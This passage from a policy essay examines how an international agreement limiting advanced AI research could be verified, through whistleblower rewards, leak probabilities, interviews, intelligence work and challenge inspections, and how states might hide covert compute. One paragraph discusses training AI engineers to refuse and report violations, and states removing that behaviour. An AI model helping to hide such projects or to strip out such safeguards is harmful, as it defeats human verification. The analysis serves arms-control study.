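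The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund of financial penalties it has collected, and in one 2025 case the whistleblower got nothing because the SEC had collected nothing. A state caught running a covert project might never pay a fine, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to fund the rewards in advance. They could base the amount on the cost of the hardware. The medium project's chips would cost $30 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 percent would be $3 million to $9 million.

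Personal safety probably matters more than money to a potential whistleblower inside a state project. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and a court in Israel sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum. Scher would extend the offer to their families, since a state can punish relatives who stay behind. The verifier might therefore have to get a family out of the country before acting on a report.

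Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A dishonest leader could make the same declaration, but it would still give staff a reason to doubt any later order to take part.

### Whistleblower laws for AI

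In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to show a gap in American law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and other AI employees were not yet illegal. A research ban written into national law would close much of this gap, because hidden research would then be illegal.

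California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must arise in one of several listed ways, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. AIWI would prefer the law to cover any danger to public health and safety, as New York's general whistleblower law does.

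SB 53 also provides for a secure reporting channel and workplace notices about employees' rights. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls these provisions a step forward. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a hidden experiment by chance might not qualify. Smaller firms are exempt, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, so the law probably wouldn't cover a contractor with 16 chips.

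A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

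These laws protect people from their employers. They help when a company hides research from its government, but much less when the government runs the project, because the employee would have to turn to the violator's own courts. An agreement would therefore need protections that the verifier or another state could provide.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of exposing a project in any year, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within *t* years is:

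1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

| People who know | Chance of exposure in two years if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 30 | 45% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.6% |

Three hundred is close to the 287 people Baker and colleagues count in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4. Both values of *p* are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance of exposure depends as much on how long the project runs as on how many people work on it. The medium project would need six weeks to repeat the experiments on Barnett's list, and in that time 300 people, each with a 1 percent yearly rate, would have only a 29 percent chance of exposing it.

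Two historical cases give a very rough idea of how often insiders reveal secrets. At least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If the laboratory averaged 3,000 staff over two and a half years, about 0.05 percent of them did so each year. The Soviet germ weapons program ran for 17 years before Pasechnik defected. If 1,000 people knew its real purpose (an invented number), the rate was about 0.006 percent a year. At that rate, 300 people would have less than a 4 percent chance of exposing a project in two years. A well-run program of rewards and asylum might raise the rate, but 1 percent a year looks optimistic for a state that chooses its staff carefully.

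The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to stay silent. In practice, a state selects people for loyalty, watches them and threatens them all in the same way, so if one keeps quiet, the others probably will too. Suppose the verifier thinks everyone on a project of 300 has the same *p*, which is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The chance of exposure in two years is then either 99.8 percent or 6 percent, which averages 53 percent. Putting the average *p* into the formula would give 95 percent, which is much too high.

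A state can also divide the work so that only 30 of the 300 people know enough to report a violation. But an event that affects many of them, such as a purge or a change of government, could help the verifier by leading several to talk at once.

Automation reduces the number of people who know about a secret project. If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project in a year, the offline project of 20 researchers would have about an 18 percent chance of exposure that year, while one run by AI systems and two technicians would have about a 2 percent chance. Baker and colleagues expect that some people, such as leaders, builders and maintenance staff, would still be involved even if AI did all the engineering.

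They also raise the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behavior from its own copy of a model, but whoever removed it could also inform on the state. Running more copies would do little to make a report more likely, because copies of one model would tend to make the same choice. Copies on an offline machine would also have no way to send a report.

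### Interviews and lie detection

An employee may unintentionally reveal a violation in an interview. Inspectors could ask several members of a team separately when they last ran a training experiment and on which cluster, then compare the answers with one another and with the log. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets.

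Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the researcher might not speak freely in front of a government official. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire interviewers from third countries to make the interviews easier to trust.

Iraq shows how hard it can be to interview people who fear their government. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them abroad with their families. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted the inspectors' terms. No interviews took place abroad before the invasion. Iraq had almost no banned weapons left to hide despite these suspicious-looking refusals, so refusing an interview is weak evidence of a violation.

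A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which delays superintelligence until 2040, better lie detectors and better checks on AI make both sides confident that no covert project remains. Current technology offers little support for this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, which record signs of stress such as pulse and breathing. But researchers have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, as Scher notes, citing a 2003 report by the US National Research Council. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

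As with the job classifiers, even a fairly good test would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors tested 5,000 technical staff, 20 of whom worked on a covert project. If the test caught 80 percent of liars and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else, it would flag 16 people from the project and 498 others. Scher thinks even unreliable signals could be useful as a reason to investigate further. Here the test would cut the number of people to investigate from 5,000 to about 500.

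Better lie detectors could expose secret researchers, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them, for example to expose political dissidents. Plan A depends on this technology, which does not yet exist and which a repressive government would be eager to have.

### Reports from the public

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, later argued that a treaty banning nuclear weapons should make reporting violations every citizen's right and duty. Such reporting is the core of societal verification, in which ordinary people and independent researchers help check an agreement. Under an AI agreement, an electrician might report an unusually large power supply, or a student might ask why a professor had stopped publishing.

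When scientists stop publishing on a topic, it can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A verifier could look for similar gaps in AI publications, although companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. Scher notes that some violators might even publish their results, for example because they object to the ban. The IAEA already reviews scientific literature as part of its inspections.

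The best measure of how much public sources can find comes from chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public evidence therefore accounts for about 45 percent of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the upper bound.

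A covert project would probably be harder to find than smuggled chips. Smugglers need customers, and CNAS found many online listings for restricted chips, whereas a state project has nothing to advertise. Indictments also depend on police powers that ordinary citizens don't have.

The public is least able to help where a government controls the press. An American who suspected a violation might tell a newspaper, but a Chinese citizen could go to prison for doing so. If the United States and China relied heavily on public reports, China would probably learn more about American violations than the United States would about Chinese ones. A channel run by the verifier would narrow this gap only if people could reach it safely.

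### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can look for a covert project without the party's cooperation. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, because an international agency with its own spies would create new security risks. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely partly on rivals watching each other, since the United States and China would each have strong reason to look for the other's violations.

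Human intelligence means recruiting people with access to secrets. Signals intelligence means intercepting communications, and agencies can also break into computers. Scher adds financial intelligence, which could reveal chip rentals or unusual hiring. An agency could combine these methods by noticing that a new company is paying several former AI researchers, intercepting calls between them, and then trying to recruit one.

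Arms control treaties give some legal protection to part of this work. From the SALT I agreements of 1972 to New START in 2010, treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed each side to use "national technical means", such as satellites and other sensors, and prohibited interference with them. They did not legalize the use of spies, and an AI agreement is unlikely to do so either.

AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons program, and an offline project gives eavesdroppers little to intercept. But its staff still have families, salaries and phones, and 20 researchers whose phones disconnect from the network at the same address every morning might attract attention. The best time to detect such a project may be while it is still buying chips and hiring people.

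*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap and flood the world with disinformation. But counterintelligence services may also use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will meet a source. A verifier might therefore need human sources more, while finding them harder to recruit and protect.

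Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or as people looking to rent chips. These could catch independent researchers and dishonest chip owners. They are less likely to catch a state project, which can recruit from its own laboratories, but fear of a sting might make outsiders reluctant to join such a project.

### False reports and misuse

An open channel attracts a lot of useless reports. Of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 came from two people. The SEC also barred five people from its whistleblower program that year for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for reports that independent evidence confirms, to discourage false allegations.

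A state that wanted to see inside a rival's military data center could plant an informant to claim that a covert project was hidden there. A party with a real covert project could send false leads until the verifier stopped trusting informants. During the Second World War, Juan Pujol, a double agent working for Britain, sent Germany reports from 27 agents he had invented. The reports supported one another because the same people had written them. Agreement among several informants is therefore strong evidence only if the verifier can establish that they are independent.

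The most useful reports contain something that inspectors can check. Vanunu had photographs, and an AI whistleblower might have a building's address, the serial numbers of its chips or the hash of a file. Inspectors told only that a project exists "somewhere in the west of the country" would not know where to look, even if the claim were true.

All these methods could also be used for repression. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had more than 170,000 informants reporting on their fellow citizens. Scher considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive and harder to misuse than some of the other checks. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what inspectors may ask. Employees could then tell their own government if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

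That protects the party from the verifier, but it doesn't protect the party's own researchers. A government could accuse a critic of doing banned research and present the arrest as compliance with the agreement. To make this harder, the agreement could require evidence from code, chips or records before a court convicts anyone, and let the verifier examine that evidence.

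## Deciding where to inspect and what remains hidden

An informant's tip or a gap in the chip balance does little good until inspectors follow it up. They can't visit every suspicious building, so the verifier has to choose among many weak leads. It also has to decide how much doubt should remain after a visit that finds nothing.

### Routine, random and challenge inspections

Routine audits check a declared site against what the party has said about it. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, does this at chemical plants and met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

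A party can prepare for a scheduled audit, so some visits should be random. Suppose inspectors visit a random 200 of a party's 2,000 declared data centers each year (invented numbers). If the party did restricted research at 20 of them, inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 20 in a year. If it used only one, the chance would be 10 percent. Inspectors choosing from the declared data centers would never pick an undeclared site.

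Challenge inspections are meant mainly for undeclared sites, and six of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere on the territory of another member, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters vote. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and within 12 hours of the arrival it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The host can negotiate over the boundary and over access to particular rooms, but it must let the team in within 108 hours of arrival. The inspectors then normally have 84 hours to inspect the site.

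That timetable is too slow for AI. A party can wipe its drives in minutes, and the chips are easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the small project's two servers would fit in a van. The medium project's 125 servers weigh about 16 tons, which one large truck could carry. Only the large project, at about 1,600 tons, would need a conspicuous convoy. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors in within hours of a request, with satellite monitoring of the roads from the moment the request is made.

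There is no public record of a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered one after an attack in Douma killed about 43 people, and called the idea "uncharted territory". Even so, the OPCW's members have repeatedly asked it to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025), and its staff train for one, according to a later OPCW submission to the United Nations.

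The likely reasons are political. The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025), so a government has to make the accusation. That government may have to reveal how it got its information, may look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection request in return. The United States has publicly accused Iran of violating the convention since 2018 without requesting an inspection.

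New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, avoided this problem with a quota. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without alleging anything, and together they made 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. Inspectors could visit only sites named under the treaty. An AI agreement could also give each party a few visits a year to any location, so that using one would not amount to an accusation.

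### Choosing a building

The verifier can use odds to decide which buildings to inspect. Suppose it believes that 10 of a country's 100,000 mid-sized commercial buildings hide a covert cluster, so the odds for any one building are about 1 to 10,000. Each clue multiplies the odds by how much more common it is at hidden clusters than elsewhere. If a building has a steady one-megawatt load, and such loads are 20 times as common at hidden clusters, its odds rise to 1 to 500. If its owner is also a new company with no visible income, and that clue is 25 times as common, they rise to 1 to 20. A tip naming the street, if it multiplies the odds by another 20, makes them even, which is a 50 percent chance.

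All these factors are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the clues are independent. If the informant told the verifier about both the company and the street, the two clues should count roughly as one. None of the clues would justify a visit alone, but the example still shows why a verifier should keep weak leads on file.

### Comparing the routes

The table compares the ways to bypass the log. Entries marked M are based at least partly on measurements or published records, and the others are judgments. The delay column is entirely judgment, informed by the weapons programs, where exposure took from months to 17 years.

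| Route | Smallest useful scale | Main trace | Check most likely to find it | Likely delay | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | 16 H100s (M) | Missing chips; heavy cooling and power use above 10 MW (M) | Chip balance, then informants | Months to years | Most sites below 10 MW |
| Tampered hardware | One stolen key | Altered circuits, or power use that doesn't match the log | Dismantling random chips; independent power readings (M) | Months | A few altered chips among thousands |
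| Research inside permitted jobs | One job | Code, and weights shared between jobs | Code review | Days to months | Experiments with a plausible lawful purpose |
| People and offline machines | A few researchers and 16 H100s (M) | Researchers who change jobs or stop publishing | Informants and interviews | Years | Probably most of it |
| Work abroad or with contractors | 16 H100s (M) | Contracts and payments (M) | Customer checks and financial intelligence | Months to years | Small rentals, and hosts outside the agreement |
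| Copied weights | One copy | Data leaving the site | Output checks (M) and searches at the door | Days, or never | Copies made before the agreement |
| Exemptions | Whatever the rule allows | The number of exempt chips | Counting and metering those chips | None for the chips | The work done on them |

The evidence for the marked entries varies in strength. The 16-chip figure comes from Barnett's record of past research, while the 10 MW limit depends on one satellite classifier and a few small sites.

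A party can also combine routes. Baker and colleagues point out that the usual assumption, that a violator will pick the route with the weakest check, ignores small violations that add up. For example, a party could run the medium project on 400 chips in an undeclared building, 300 rented abroad and 300 in declared data centers, where they would fall within the sensors' margin of error. The people checking each route might all decide that the discrepancy was too small to pursue, so one office should see all the discrepancies together.

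### One project at three sizes

Suppose a state holds back some chips before the agreement begins and has its own scientists use them to improve training methods.

Physical searches are almost useless for finding a project that uses only 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 cards could replace the project's chips. A verifier who wanted to account for every cluster of this size would have to monitor people who own gaming cards. An informant could expose the project, or it could be discovered when someone uses its results in a large declared run. The project is also slow, which limits the danger to the rest of the world.

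At 1,000 H100s, the state needs about $30 million of chips and a megawatt of power. Satellites are still little help, and Koopmanschap and Barten can narrow the number of data centers at least this large only to between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide. But the chip balance might show the gap, and builders, suppliers and technicians know about the site. This size is the hardest for the verifier because a project this large can make quick progress and still look ordinary.

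Nearly every check could detect some sign of 100,000 hidden H100s. The state would have to hide 100 to 150 MW of power use, $3 billion of spending and a large workforce. It could still split the chips among sites too small to stand out, but that would require more staff and deliveries.

### Combining the checks

Suppose the verifier has three ways to find the medium project within two years. The chip balance has a 50 percent chance, informants have 40 percent, and intercepted communications have 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all three fail:

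1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

Three mediocre checks would therefore find the project 79 percent of the time, which is the argument for having many layers. But if a state runs the project, a single security service might forge the chip records, watch the staff and keep the project off the phone network. If there is a 50 percent chance that the service can defeat all three checks, the chance of finding the project falls to about 40 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance, it falls to about 16 percent.

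The verifier might have already accounted for the security service when it estimated 50, 40 and 30 percent. The combined chance would still be below 79 percent, because the checks would tend to fail together, but it would be at least 50 percent, the chance of the best check alone.

Including a check that the party's security service can't reach would limit this loss. If the chip balance used sales records held in another country, it would keep its 50 percent chance even when the service defeated the other two checks. If the service had a 50 percent chance of defeating those two, the combined figure would be about 65 percent instead of 40. Nvidia's records could provide such a check for American chips in China, but not for Huawei's chips.

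A verifier can use the same numbers to estimate how likely a covert project is after a search finds nothing. Suppose it initially puts the chance at 20 percent, then searches for two years without success.

| Project | Chance of finding it if it exists (invented) | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 18% |
| Medium | 40% | 13% |
| Large | 90% | 2% |

A search that finds nothing is good evidence against the existence of a large project but almost no evidence against the existence of a small one. A verifier that reports "no violation found" should say what size of violation it could have found.

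### Finding the project in time

Even with a 79 percent chance of detection over two years, detection may come too late. If the chance is the same every day, the chance of detection is about 9 percent in the first six weeks, the time the medium project needs to repeat Barnett's published experiments. It rises to 65 percent after 16 months, the time needed if failed attempts add ten times as much computing. With the 40 percent two-year figure, the chances are 3 and 29 percent.

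The IAEA handles this by defining how much material matters and how fast a state could use it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. It is 7 to 10 days for metal, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of metal within about one month. For plutonium still in used fuel, the conversion time is 1 to 3 months and the detection goal is about three months. For low-enriched uranium, they are 3 to 12 months and about a year. The goal for metal is longer than its conversion time, so even the IAEA accepts some risk of detecting a diversion too late.

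An AI equivalent would have to count computing over time, because a chip is not used up. Barnett's published experiments add up to about 1,400 H100-months (one H100 running for a month at 40 percent of its peak). If an agreement took that as its significant quantity, the conversion times would be:

| Project | Published experiments only | Including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 years | 82 years |
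| Medium | 6 weeks | 16 months |
| Large | 10 hours | 5 days |

The times for the large project are unrealistically short, because researchers need to see one result before planning the next experiment. Still, no inspection schedule would be frequent enough to catch the project once it was running. The verifier would have to find it while the state was still buying chips or building. The small project leaves years for an informant to come forward. Monthly checks would make sense for the medium project if there were a check that could find it.

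Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times as fast would raise their cost by about the same factor. They also see little value in saving a few hours when governments would take days to discuss the result.

The comparison with uranium has a serious weakness, because physicists know what makes a bomb but nobody knows which discovery would give a state a lead that others couldn't reverse. The significant quantity would also shrink over time. If efficiency tripled each year, it would fall from 1,400 H100-months to about 160 in two years.

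Whether late detection is a disaster depends on how long a lead lasts. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks early warning is worth having if rivals can catch up, because it saves them from racing blindly. If a temporary lead could become permanent, a country that expected to be ahead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

### Whether a small share of the world's chips matters

Plan A is more reassuring. In its scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. Plan A argues that because computing power drives progress, a project with half a percent as much as the world devotes to that work would advance very slowly. It also argues, with less confidence, that inspectors would very likely find a project that large.

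Forethought's formula gives a rough limit on the project's pace. Even with unlimited AI researchers, the project could reach at most 16 percent of the present pace of a developer with 100 million chips if ρ is −0.2, and about 3 percent if ρ is −0.4. If ρ is zero, the formula sets no limit and the argument is much weaker.

A covert project can use whatever lawful researchers discover while keeping its own discoveries secret. The Plan A team gives this as a main reason for letting computing power grow while holding back better algorithms. They say algorithms spread to covert projects but chips don't.

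That defense conflicts with another part of the plan, which would make developers' research ideas public. One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario instead wanted to limit research ideas to people with security clearances and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Someone on the scenario's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that the critic's scheme would give both governments any dangerous discovery, which either could then use in secret.

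Holding back lawful research also weakens the comparison of chip numbers. A covert project only has to discover something that the agreement has stopped the owners of 100 million chips from looking for. A critic in the same discussion noted that a single efficient algorithm would have a much larger effect in a world that had kept adding chips while suppressing better methods. The discoverer might have few chips, but anyone who later broke the agreement openly could run the algorithm on millions.

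The argument also depends on the kind of agreement. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden H100s would be 0.05 percent of the world's stock, but under an agreement that dismantled most AI chips, the same cluster could be among the most powerful in the world. MIRI's draft treaty would largely stop frontier research, so a covert project would get ahead even if it progressed slowly.

### Acting on ambiguous evidence

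Most findings will not prove a violation. If a cluster used 5 percent more power than its log implied, for example, a broken cooling pump might explain it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection, but Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier could do next, starting with a request for an explanation. They suggest making such requests through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in earlier arms control.

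If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier could investigate that site more intensively, by sampling more chips, rerunning more jobs or interviewing more staff. This also takes up the party's time and money, which gives it a reason to keep good records. The next step is to reveal more, although even a few kilobytes of output could give away a valuable algorithm. A check that normally reports only pass or fail could report details, and people could read code that only software had examined before. Baker and colleagues would have the party's own employees read the code first, and the verifier's staff only if necessary.

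In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those chips but would not affect hidden chips, and the economic cost would be great.

How sure the verifier should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the party is guilty, *B* the benefit of acting against a guilty party, and *C* the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile when:

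*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong accusation would do four times as much harm as a right one would do good, the verifier should be more than 80 percent sure before making it. If an unnecessary visit would do a tenth as much harm as a successful one would do good, about 9 percent is enough. The building with even odds would therefore justify a visit but not an accusation. The threshold also falls when the project is about to succeed, because waiting is then dangerous and *B* is larger.

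A wrong accusation can do serious harm even if it doesn't lead to a war like the one in Iraq. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks before it could dock in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors searched it with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. The United States said it had acted in good faith and refused to apologize. Under an AI agreement, a similar mistake could lead the accused party to restrict access or withdraw, and other governments would be slower to believe the next accusation.

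A public accusation should therefore rest on something that other states can check for themselves, such as undeclared chips with readable serial numbers, or a log entry that doesn't match a rerun. A false alarm rate, an anonymous tip or a refused interview would not be enough. Refusing access to a site could be enough if the agreement makes refusal a violation, because the verifier then has to prove only that the party kept inspectors out. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, so they don't have to negotiate this during a crisis.

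A careful party might keep every violation too small to prove. If five suspected violations each had a 30 percent chance of being real, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one was, provided that they didn't share a cause such as a faulty sensor. The verifier could be fairly sure that the party had cheated and still be unable to say when. Baker and colleagues suggest responding with partial penalties, or with penalties applied only some of the time, so that a series of ambiguous violations is still punished.
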